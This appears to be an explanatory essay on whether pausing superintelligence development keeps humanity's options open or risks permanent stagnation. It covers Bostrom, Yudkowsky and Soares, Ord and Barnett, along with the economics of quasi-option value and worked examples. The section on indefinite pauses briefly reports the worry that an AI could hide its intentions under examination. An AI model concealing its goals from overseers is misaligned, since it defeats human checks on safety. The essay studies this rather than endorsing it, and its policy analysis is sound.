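# The option value of pausing a risky technology and the danger of lasting stagnation

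## What a pause, a lasting stagnation and an irreversible choice are

A pause is a temporary halt to developing or deploying a dangerous technology. The usual argument for pausing is that a society that halts a safe technology can start work again later, whereas if it presses ahead with one that turns out to be lethal on a global scale, there may be nobody left to correct the error. Critics reply that a temporary halt can become permanent, because laws, agencies and habits of mind can form around it until nobody is able or willing to lift it. A civilisation that gave up an important enough technology for good could lose most of what its future might have held.

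Superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, is a clear case of the problem. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that it could cure diseases, reverse ageing and help governments avoid war, but he grants that it might also kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Surgery may kill the patient, but each day without it brings a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and waiting might bring a more skilful surgeon. He prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette because not building superintelligence is also dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom argues against, think that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. They want nations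 to ban advanced AI worldwide, along with the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms.

### Kinds of halt

People use "pause" for very different proposals. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) described a debate that year on pausing AI whose participants all thought the technology dangerous but disagreed about what a pause would be, whether one was possible, and whether it would help.

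Strictly, a pause is a halt that its sponsors intend to lift, either on a fixed date or once a condition is met, such as a safety standard. A moratorium without an end date also stops the work, but it leaves open when, and sometimes whether, the work will resume. Permanent relinquishment is a decision to give up the technology altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were threatening to make humans an endangered species, and he proposed relinquishment. According to a report on the essay from the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy, he meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

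People can support an open-ended moratorium on a technology without wanting to relinquish it forever. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would have unlimited duration, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

*Deconfusing Pauses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the proposals by purpose. Some people want a long-term global moratorium as the end state, with an international institution strong enough to bind both states and private companies and to prevent the technology however much the surrounding science changes. Others want to slow development, perhaps for years or decades, so that researchers might solve the safety problem or governments might build better controls. Ordinary safety rules, controls on computing power or a ban by one country could all slow development, and the writer doubts that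 slowing would automatically turn into an indefinite moratorium. One commenter would welcome a moratorium of years or decades, "but only if we eventually lift it". Another contributor replied that a halt lasting well beyond decades would be very desirable if anyone could sustain it.

An entrenched pause is a halt that is designed to be temporary but becomes permanent in practice. Among the ways a pause could go wrong, Bostrom lists a brief moratorium that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", and he adds that governments might extend one indefinitely without ever formally making it permanent. In its first years, an entrenched pause looks just like a pause that ends on schedule, so advocates and critics can disagree about which of the two a proposal is. Some arrangements make entrenchment easier than others. Bostrom observes that a pause by the leading developer alone expires once a competitor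 catches up, whereas a strictly enforced international prohibition leaves no place where development could continue.

### What "irreversible" means

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, uses "irreversible" for choices that use up future flexibility and for the loss of things qualitatively unlike any replacement, such as a species. The first meaning ties irreversibility to option value (the worth of keeping a choice open). He observed that in a looser sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs only one way. If a government delays an Alaskan drilling project for five years, for example, the oil does not arrive when it would have. By that standard, a halt to any useful technology is irreversible from its first day, because people go without its benefits in the meantime.

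For halts, it is more useful to ask what prevents going back. The obstacle may be physical, meaning that no one could restore what is gone. Extinction is the clearest example, though Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, considers the possible exception that a new intelligent species might evolve during the billion or so years for which Earth may stay habitable. He thinks this is far from certain, and even less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. The new species might also lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

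The obstacle may instead be institutional. People who could in principle develop the technology survive, but those in power prevent them from doing so. Bostrom's example is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He suggests that ubiquitous surveillance and neurochemical manipulation might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

A choice may be reversible but costly to undo. Sunstein warns that nations that postpone precautions against climate change may find the results irreversible "or at best difficult and expensive to reverse". Researchers could likewise rebuild a field that had lost its laboratories, funding and trained staff, but it would be expensive.

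The argument for pausing depends on physical irreversibility, since extinction leaves nobody to try again. The reply depends on institutional irreversibility, since an entrenched pause leaves billions of people alive and the technology still physically possible. Neither side can make its case by showing only that an outcome is hard to reverse. If a country lifts a ban after spending a great deal of money and effort, the ban was not permanent, so a critic who wants to show that halts become permanent needs stronger evidence. Similarly, a disaster that kills many people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild is not irreversible in the sense that advocates of pausing need. Bostrom thinks one might expect survivors to rebuild civilisation eventually even after a global nuclear war.

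Institutional obstacles can also weaken over time, as when a regime falls, whereas extinction never becomes easier to undo. Bostrom points out that the longer the period one considers, the likelier it is that a technological standstill will break, either upward into renewed progress or downward into collapse and perhaps extinction. That favours the advocate of pausing, because a regime that can fall is unlikely to last for ever. But the critic can reply that a political obstacle still causes a physically irreversible loss if it lasts until a war, an asteroid or the brightening sun ends human life.

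In *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, Sims and Finnoff (2014) analysed decisions in which environmental damage is permanent and money spent preventing it cannot be recovered. Permanent damage favours more protective policies, while sunk costs favour less protective ones, and two thresholds, one environmental and one economic, guide the response. The dispute over pausing is similar, but in place of the sunk cost is the risk that politics could make a pause impossible to lift.

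### Existential catastrophe and the maxipok rule

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines the worst outcomes on either side. He calls a risk existential if it could end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or drastically and permanently destroy its chances of developing in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe is such an outcome when it happens. By "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include descendants who had changed too much to belong to *Homo sapiens*.

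Bostrom's division of existential catastrophes into four classes depends on the idea of technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. A mature civilisation could presumably colonise space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build superintelligent minds. It counts as mature if it could develop and deploy these technologies easily and quickly, even if it chooses not to.

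| Class | What happens | Forms |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Unrecovered collapse, plateauing, recurrent collapse |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed | Unconsummated realization (mature technology never put to good use), ephemeral realization (a good start that is bound to decay) |
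| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, and later events ruin them for good | |

When critics of pausing warn of permanent, or lasting, stagnation, they mean plateauing, in which progress flattens out at a level perhaps somewhat above today's but far below maturity. A plateau requires only that civilisation stop advancing, whereas unrecovered collapse and recurrent collapse both require it to fall. Bostrom judged in 2013 that rapid social and technological change made plateauing appear less imminent, though he described ways it might happen. He also noted that a system of global control strong enough to monitor everyone, or to censor dangerous knowledge indefinitely, would create a risk of permanent stagnation unless it had adequate safeguards.

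A society that permanently gives up one narrow technology but keeps developing the rest may still come close to the feasible maximum, so an entrenched pause is not necessarily a plateau. Superintelligence is a harder case, because Bostrom includes the capacity to build superintelligent minds among his examples of what a mature civilisation would have. A permanent and effective ban on building them would therefore come close to lasting stagnation by definition.

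The definition leaves open how bad that would be. Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and he says it is not true by definition that existential catastrophes are bad. One could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain to happen. So someone convinced that a technology would kill everyone could accept every definition here and still prefer a permanent halt.

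Under Bostrom's maxipok rule, people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He argues that such a catastrophe would destroy so much future value that reducing the risk of one should dominate other aims. But he calls maxipok at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", since there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. Maxipok differs from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst case. No action removes existential risk entirely, because a physical disturbance that began in a distant galaxy could destroy Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore doom whatever people do, and under maximin they should enjoy themselves as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok avoids this result because it is based on probabilities.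 It does not automatically favour a halt, because it counts both extinction and lasting stagnation as failures.

### The risks of acting and of waiting

Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when a technology is introduced. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other causes while people wait. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls these step risk and state risk, respectively, and traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. State risk accumulates with exposure. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to have struck Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. In the surgical comparison, the transition risk is dying during the operation, and the background risk is dying from the untreated heart condition.

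A pause can lower transition risk if people use the time to make the technology safer, but it exposes them to more background risk while it lasts. Bostrom expects background existential risk to rise as other powerful technologies emerge. The chance that the pause becomes permanent fits neither category neatly, because it accumulates each year, as background risk does, but results from the decision to wait.

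How serious these dangers are depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view considers only people who exist now, while an impersonal view also includes possible future people. The two views differ sharply over delay. Some 170,000 people die every day, and those who die during a halt lose whatever the technology would have given them, a loss that is irreversible in the physical sense. On the impersonal view, the length of a halt matters far less than whether it ends. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom called a delay of even several million years "brief" compared with the resources that a mature civilisation could eventually use.

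His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts the person-affecting view throughout. He explained in a note that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it for future work "which might never get done". The paper's conclusions about timing therefore do not carry over to someone who also counts future generations.

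## The case that a pause keeps the choice open

The argument for keeping the choice open does not depend on showing that a technology will probably kill everyone. Someone who expects it to do a great deal of good can accept the argument, as long as they are unsure and think more time would help. In its strongest form it runs:

1. If people go ahead and the technology turns out to be catastrophic, they cannot undo the decision.
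2. If people pause, they can still go ahead later and gain nearly as much.
3. During the pause they will learn something that could change their decision, or build something that makes the technology safer.
4. The cost of the delay is small beside what is at stake.

Therefore they should pause now and decide later.

The fact that people can undo a pause but may be unable to undo the alternative is little reason to pause unless they learn something in the meantime. If they know no more at the end of a pause than at the beginning, they face the same gamble a few years later and have gone without the benefits in between. So the argument supports a pause only while there is something worth finding out or building. Anyone who relies on it must also be willing to let the technology go ahead if the findings are good enough. Someone who would refuse to build it whatever researchers discovered needs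 a different argument, such as that the world would be better off without the technology even if it were safe.

The argument for a pause is strongest when a technology's first serious failure might be impossible to recover from and researchers could understand its dangers better with more time. It is not a general case for delaying large changes. Industrialisation changed the world irreversibly, but it is hard to see what an eighteenth-century government would have learned by holding back the steam engine for thirty years. Many of the harms also came gradually enough for people to respond, for example with factory laws and sewers.

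### Who holds it

During a pause, people might also learn more about what they ought to want. In the "Keeping our options alive" section of his 2013 paper, Bostrom suggested that humanity's present understanding of value may be confused, and that people may not yet be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he wrote, there is "great option value" in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise value and steer towards it. He imagined a genie that would reliably grant humanity any future it wished for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that seemed best but was in fact dismal.

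Bostrom thought people should aim to gain far better knowledge and judgement, far better global cooperation, and much more technology, without corrupting their values on the way. Technology and cooperation would give them more futures to choose from, and better judgement would help them choose.

He used all this to argue for preventing existential catastrophe, not to recommend a pause. But he said that the shortest path to that state may not be the best one, since some capabilities might doom any civilisation that acquired them before it had enough insight and coordination. He compared discovery to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball would be a discovery that makes enormous harm easy and leaves no feasible defence. Nuclear weapons might have been one if the fissile material they require were not rare and expensive to manufacture. A society worried about black balls has a reason to hold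 back some lines of research until it can defend itself.

Bostrom also compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which counts against stopping for good. A rocket can stay on its launch pad or drift in space for a long time, but it can't stay in mid-air. If it burned just enough fuel to hover, it would stay up longer but then crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and escape Earth's gravity. On his account, a pause keeps options open only if it improves the chance of eventually reaching mature technology safely.

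The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have called for a "long reflection". In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord set out a three-phase strategy for humanity, which the post *What is existential security* reproduces. Humanity should first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". It should then take time, in the long reflection, to work out what kind of future would be best, and only after that try to achieve it. MacAskill had discussed the idea earlier in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interview appears in the collection *Quotes about the long reflection*, whose compiler found very few public sources on the subject from before Ord's book. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill described a stable world, safe from disaster, in which people could debate what a flourishing society would be like.

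A pause on one dangerous technology is much smaller than a long reflection. It also begins while other dangers remain, whereas Ord puts the reflection after humanity has become safe. Both are meant to put off irreversible choices until people understand them better. MacAskill has since applied this reasoning to AI. His essay *How to Make the Future Better*, part of the *Better Futures* series from the research organisation Forethought, lists ways of keeping options open, including slowing the "intelligence explosion" (a sudden acceleration in AI progress) and making commitments explicitly temporary.

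Toby Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, according to the summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He argues that a pause implies development will resume automatically, while a moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it. He thinks people should meet ordinary standards of evidence before imposing enormous risks on strangers, and that Silicon Valley, or even the West, should not decide before most of the world has seriously considered the question. In his view, building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. A moratorium would therefore give time to find out what people want as well as whether the technology is safe.

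Yudkowsky and Soares's own writing supports Bostrom's reading that they want superintelligence eventually. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) does not look fundamentally unsolvable to them. But they think humans are nowhere close to a solution, and that researchers are as bad at recognizing a real one as alchemists were at judging recipes for gold. They therefore suggest using biotechnology to make some people more intelligent, and creating a "crack team" to help steer the world through the transition to superintelligence. The team might need years or decades, so AI companies would have to shut down first. In a call for collaborators, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they describe alignment as probably solvable in principle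 but far beyond what today's researchers could manage "on the first critical try".

Yudkowsky and Soares make the option-value argument with very pessimistic assumptions, namely that failure is final, that success is possible, and that time would help the right people achieve it. They admit they are very uncertain whether enhancing human intelligence would work, and they want humanity to invest in several other approaches that do not rely on AI.

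Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty is harder to read as a way of keeping the choice open. In the *Preamble*, the parties affirm the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions might change. But *Article XV*, which makes the treaty's duration unlimited, has no clause ending it once researchers have solved alignment. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, and it can still face enforcement measures afterwards if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. One country therefore cannot regain the freedom to build by leaving. The parties would have to replace the treaty together, as governments replaced the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs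 and Trade, or let it collapse, as the intermediate-range nuclear missile treaty did after the United States withdrew in 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares cite both precedents. They also say in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* that they are not policymakers and that the text is only an illustrative example.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, has been more explicit about ending a pause. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would halt dangerous advances "until AI development can proceed without these risks".

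### The economics of choices that cannot be undone

Economists worked out the logic of waiting while thinking about parks and wild land. In 1964 Burton Weisbrod argued that people may be willing to pay to keep a place like a national park available even if they never visit it, which became known as option value. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified a separate reason to keep a choice open, which they called quasi-option value.

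Arrow and Fisher considered land that a government can either preserve or develop, over two periods. If it develops the land in the first period, it can never restore it. If it preserves the land, it can still develop it in the second, when it will know more about how much people value the land in its natural state. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government that simply compared expected benefits, as it would for a reversible project, would develop too readily. It should lower its estimate of the value of developing now to reflect the choice it gives up. This holds even if the government is indifferent to risk. Claude Henry also concluded, independently, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often.

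Michael Hanemann gave the idea a precise form in *Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989). Suppose the government has preserved the land in the first period. Let D be the benefit of developing it in the second period and P the benefit of continuing to preserve it. Both are uncertain, and E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Then:

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

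The first term is the value the government can expect if it learns D and P and then picks the larger. The second is the value it can expect if it must choose knowing only their averages. The first term is always at least as large as the second, because the government can ignore what it has learned.

Hanemann defines quasi-option value by comparing waiting with learning to waiting without it. This measures the value of information given that the government has not already developed the land, so it is only part of the case for waiting. The government also has to count the first-period benefits it loses by not developing, which may be larger than the quasi-option value.

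Expecting to learn more later does not always justify more caution today, as Larry Epstein showed in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). He studied choices of degree, such as how much to invest now, when better information will arrive later. Better information tends to spread out people's later beliefs, because they end up surer one way or the other. The effect on today's choice depends on how the benefit of doing slightly more today varies with those beliefs. If the relationship is concave (its graph bends downwards), spreading out the beliefs lowers the average benefit, so people should do less now. If it is convex, they should do more, and if it is neither, no general rule applies. For example, a saver who expects to learn next year what return her savings will earn may have reason to save more or less this year, depending on her preferences.

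Permanent damage from pollution is a reason to act early, but firms' sunk costs can justify waiting. Dijkstra and van Soest (2003), in *Environmental Uncertainty and Irreversible Investments in Abatement Technology*, cite Charles Kolstad's simulation of the greenhouse effect, in which the irreversibility of the damage made no difference. In their own model, firms buy equipment that lasts two periods, and the government learns the true damage from pollution at the start of the second. They found that the government should sometimes set a lower tax in the first period when it expects worse damage. The prospect of a high tax later already encourages firms to buy the equipment, and if the damage then proves mild, they will have wasted money they cannot recover. This result holds only if firms have fairly similar investment costs.

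These complications matter less for a yes-or-no decision about something that might kill everyone. After extinction no one is left to adjust the policy, so learning can only help people who have not yet gone ahead. The complications matter more when the decision is how fast to develop a technology or how much to spend on preventing harm. An advocate of pausing cannot assume that people should do less of everything now because they will know more later.

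### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of being dangerous, and nobody yet knows which it is. Launching it is worth 100 if it is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, since that would be a catastrophe. Never launching is worth 10, because life goes on without the technology. Waiting for one period reduces the value of a successful launch by 1.

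| Choice | If safe (80%) | If dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 99 | 0 | 79.2 |
| Wait, learn whether it is dangerous, launch only if safe | 99 | 10 | 81.2 |
| Wait, learn, and fix the danger half the time | 99 | 54.5 | 90.1 |

Someone who ignored the possibility of learning would value launching now at 80 and waiting at 79.2, and so would launch now. Learning raises the value of waiting to 81.2, which makes waiting the better choice. The quasi-option value is this increase of 2. The net advantage of waiting is only 1.2, because the delay itself lowers the expected value by 0.8.

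The result depends on the inputs. Even though waiting would reveal for certain whether the technology is dangerous, launching at once would be better if a one-period delay reduced the payoff by more than 2.5, if the chance of danger were below one in eleven, or if never launching were worth less than 4. The last condition matters because finding out that a technology is dangerous helps only because people can then choose to do without it. Someone who thinks a world without the technology would be almost as bad as a catastrophe therefore has little to gain from finding out.

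In the last row of the table, researchers can also use the pause to fix the danger. Half of the dangerous cases then end in a successful launch worth 99 and half in abandonment worth 10, for an average of 54.5. This makes waiting worth 90.1, and most of the improvement does not depend on the value of abandonment. If never launching were worth nothing, waiting would still be worth 89.1. A pause used to make a technology safer is therefore much easier to defend than one used only to test it, especially to people who regard giving it up as a disaster.

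The example also shows why someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky or Soares might want a halt to end. If the chance of danger is 95% and everything else stays the same, launching now is worth 5, less than the 10 from never launching, so stopping is justified even without option value. But waiting, with an even chance of fixing whatever danger there is, would be worth nearly 57, and almost all of that value comes from what happens after the halt.

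### Where the premises could fail

On the impersonal view, the deaths a delay allows are few compared with the future lives at stake. Bostrom estimated that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years with at least a billion people living on it, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. About 62 million people die in a year, so that reduction would justify a year's delay even if the technology could have saved all of them. A year's delay is much harder to justify for someone who counts only people alive today. Ord equates a 1% chance of extinction with roughly 80 million expected deaths. By that crude count, a year's pause would need to remove nearly 0.8 percentage points of risk to make up for the deaths it allowed. The fourth premise is therefore easy to grant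 on the impersonal view but needs evidence if only people alive today count.

Waiting must also be tolerably safe. Suppose that, in the example, the waiting period carried a risk of an unrelated catastrophe that a successful launch now would have averted. If that risk were above about 1.5%, launching now would be better than waiting to learn. If researchers had an even chance of fixing the technology's danger, the tolerable risk would rise to about 11%. The figures are invented, but they show how a modest background risk can cancel the whole value of the information.

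Small yearly risks also add up over a long halt. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, which Bostrom noted amounts to about 9.5% over a century. Over a thousand years it is 63%. This is why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection. People who want to spend centuries thinking must first lower the yearly risk and keep it falling, and pausing one technology does not do that by itself.

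The claim about learning depends on an accurate test, and the example assumes a perfect one. If the test caught only half of the dangerous cases, waiting would be worth 80.2, barely more than launching now. False alarms are worse. If the test wrongly flagged more than about one in 60 safe technologies as dangerous, and people gave up the technology for good each time, waiting would be worse than launching at once. Each such mistake replaces a success worth 99 with a fallback worth 10. People can reduce the damage by testing again before they give up, but that adds further delay.

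Arrow and Fisher also assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. For some technologies, researchers may learn most by working with the technology itself. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom expects the fastest progress on the safety of superintelligence to come once researchers can study systems that are ready to deploy. If a halt comes too early, researchers might therefore learn less from it than its advocates hope. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect to learn safely from such systems, which is partly why they would rather use the time gained by a halt to make people smarter.

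Information is useful only if it affects what people do. In a model in Bostrom's paper, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and hold back if they go badly, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends crucially on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results determine what they do. In the worked example, leaders who launched whatever the tests showed would get 79.2, which is worse than if they had not waited.

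A pause is worth much less if leaders would not or could not launch after good news. In the example, a pause that nobody could ever lift would be worth 10, whatever researchers discovered, against 80 for launching straight away. A pause keeps the option open only if somebody keeps the scientists, equipment and legal authority needed to start again, and if governments still want to use them. The form of the halt also affects whether work restarts. Under Ord's moratorium, nothing restarts until society decides to allow it, so doing nothing prolongs the ban. He also thinks a long moratorium might come to seem normal and become easier to maintain, which would help prevent a reckless launch but make a justified one less likely.

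## The case that restraint can close the choice too

Critics of pausing think a halt can destroy options as well as preserve them, because it may become permanent, or because lifting it may be more dangerous than never having paused. Anyone who argues from option value therefore has to count the options lost by pausing as well as those lost by going ahead.

### An indefinite pause

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published an essay against an indefinite pause on AI, though he was unsure about a brief one. He defined an indefinite pause as legal restrictions with no fixed, predictable end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with governments leaving the industry alone. He counted AI as advanced if it could do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent thought. He put the chance that society would impose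 an indefinite pause at between 10% and 50%.

This definition would cover an open-ended moratorium that governments lifted after fifteen years, as well as a ban that its sponsors always meant to keep. Barnett's range is therefore not an estimate of how often temporary pauses become permanent.

He thought an indefinite pause could come about in three ways. Governments might pass an open-ended ban because they feared AI, extend a pause introduced as temporary, or regulate so strictly that development stayed legal but became impossible in practice.

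Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default. He knew of no way to prove that a new AI system is safe, and many people worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove safety before releasing anything, he doubted they could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries. People who wanted to protect jobs or preferred the status quo might also defend the pause.

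This objection is strong against a pause that can end only with proof, but weaker against one that ends when the risk falls below a stated level. One commenter replied that a pause of decades would be worthwhile if it gave even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. Another wanted to let safe systems go ahead but keep strict limits forever on any system not rigorously shown to be safe, and would consider a permanent ban on unsafe AI a success.

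Barnett accepted that a long pause would leave more time for safety research, philosophy and better policy. But he expected each extra year to add less than the one before, while the downsides of the pause kept growing.

### How people keep putting it off

People can postpone something forever without deciding to give it up. Bostrom gives the example of someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by something like 50% a minute, which would be absurd in any other setting. A better explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over the next few moments but hardly distinguish between two distant dates. When the launch date for a technology arrives, those in charge postpone it, and they do the same on the next date they set.

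Suppose, for example, that officials give full weight to what happens this year and half weight to everything later. A launch brings fear and disruption worth −6 in the year it happens, and benefits worth 10 afterwards. Launching this year looks like a loss of 1, because the officials count the benefits as only 5. Launching next year looks like a gain of 2, half of the net benefit of 4. They therefore schedule the launch for next year, but when next year comes they make the same calculation and postpone again. They never launch, even though they sincerely intend to each time.

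Bostrom adds that a delay can be extended again and again even when nobody is inconsistent. Suppose the people who control the decision are never very old or very sick, and would be better off waiting a few decades. After those decades, a new cohort has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait a few decades more.

Delay of this second kind should end if safety research continues, because each cohort then faces a smaller danger than the last, and eventually one should prefer to launch. The delay can be endless only if research stalls or later cohorts demand more safety than earlier ones did. The second possibility is plausible. Bostrom cites work by the economists Hall and Jones, who point out that as societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to people while extra years of life keep their value. A rich society might therefore refuse a risk that its poorer ancestors would have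 taken.

Changing attitudes can also make a pause harder to end. Bostrom thinks a moratorium based on pragmatic expert advice is less likely to last too long than one that follows a mass political campaign against AI, because such a campaign can stigmatise the idea of superintelligence. The public alarm that makes a halt politically possible may therefore also make it hard to lift. Barnett imagined a halt lasting for centuries under a stable world government, until people came to see technological standstill as natural and desirable. He did not think this particularly plausible, but he found it odd that people so concerned about existential risk would support a regime that might bring it about.

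### What it would take to enforce

A halt lasting decades would need enforcement everywhere, and Barnett argued that the enforcement could do more damage than the delay itself. Governments share an interest in stopping tax havens but have failed, because any country that keeps its taxes low attracts capital. The reward for breaking an AI ban would be far larger. He thought a lasting pause would probably need a world government, which might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

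The technology would also get easier to build in secret. Using one estimate of the human brain's computing power, Barnett in 2023 put the cost of the computation that might eventually be enough to train a human-level AI at about $1 million. The price of computing had halved roughly every two or three years since 1945. He calculated that even if an international ban raised the cost of making chips by 1,000%, a decade of ordinary progress might bring it back down. Better algorithms were cutting costs even faster. By one estimate for computer vision, the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every nine months, though with wide uncertainty.

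Stopping improvements in algorithms would mean policing what most people regard as free speech, since many of them come from small experiments and published ideas. Barnett quoted Bostrom's scene of a world trying to contain a cheap and catastrophic technology, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that machines monitor constantly. He pointed out that decades of communist rule still shape how East Germans vote, and feared that the habits of a surveillance state would similarly outlast the pause. Bostrom also lists a strong control apparatus and a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire.

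Barnett would have accepted even a global police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence for one was too weak, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. He was judging the systems of 2023, and someone who reads the evidence differently could share all his fears about enforcement and still want the halt.

One commenter thought global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause rather than accept such a regime. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lived in closed autocracies, and that governments had grown greatly over two centuries. A critic of Bostrom's list argued that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without a global dictatorship, and that large data centres are no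 harder to control at present. This is a good answer for the early years of a halt, but it does not address Barnett's worry about what happens once a dangerous system no longer needs a large data centre.

### Returning to a worse choice

Even if people lift a pause, the technology they return to may be more dangerous than the one they stopped. Bostrom describes a halt on developing AI during which chips and algorithms keep improving. When the halt ends, developers can use several years of improvements at once. Progress is then explosive, and society has had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern the technology.

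This backlog, or overhang, could also help make a pause permanent. Barnett argued that society would foresee the sudden jump and extend the halt to avoid it, which would make the jump larger. The critic of Bostrom's list replied that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and make it taboo, so no overhang would build up. But governments would then have to police much of computer science, not just the largest projects. Advocates would therefore find it hard to both reduce the danger of resuming and keep enforcement narrow for long.

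A pause can also use up the chance to pause later. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse another when it would do more good. Warnings that governments ignore can have a similar effect if no disaster follows, because people stop believing those who gave them. A campaign for a pause may also provoke AI companies and their supporters into playing down the risks and pushing safety researchers aside.

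Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move underground or to less cooperative states. A national security exemption could shift it into the military, with more secrecy and more emphasis on destructive uses. Signatories to an international pause might cheat, or accuse each other of cheating, causing the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent. Hasty rules might add paperwork and slow useful applications without reducing the real dangers. A recession caused by the pause might make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

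The critic fairly objected that most of these describe a failed pause, and that they give no reason to think going faster would be safer. But governments cannot guarantee that a pause will succeed, so the value of attempting one depends on how likely each kind of failure is and how much harm it would do.

### Irreversible damage and irreversible policy

Environmental economists have studied a similar problem, in which both the danger and the precaution may be permanent. Early work on irreversible development by Arrow, Fisher and Henry favoured caution. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (working paper 1998, journal version 2000) examines what happens when the precaution has an unrecoverable cost.

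Lasting pollution is a reason to act early, while spending that can't be recovered, such as on equipment for cleaning emissions, is a reason to wait for more information. A standard comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out both effects, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives a numerical example. A policy that would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year costs $2 billion, none of it recoverable. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. After ten years, the damage per ton will change permanently to $10 or $30 a year, with equal probability. Future sums are discounted at 4% a year, and 2% of the accumulated pollution disappears each year.

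The government does better to wait ten years and adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be high, although the standard comparison favours adopting it at once by $0.5 billion. Waiting is better by only about $87 million, and this advantage depends on how long the pollution lasts. If only 1% of the pollution disappears each year, adopting the policy immediately is better by $162 million.

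The economic case for halting a technology early depends mostly on how much of the cost the government can recover by repealing the halt. Acting early is better if the government can recover more than about 75%. If it can recover 90%, acting at once is better by $98 million.

Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty favoured delay. If the damage per ton might turn out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, the average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million, because the government would regret acting early more if the damage proved low. In the 1998 model, where information keeps arriving and the policy can start at any time, uncertainty doubled the level of damage at which the government should act, from $16 to $32 a ton.

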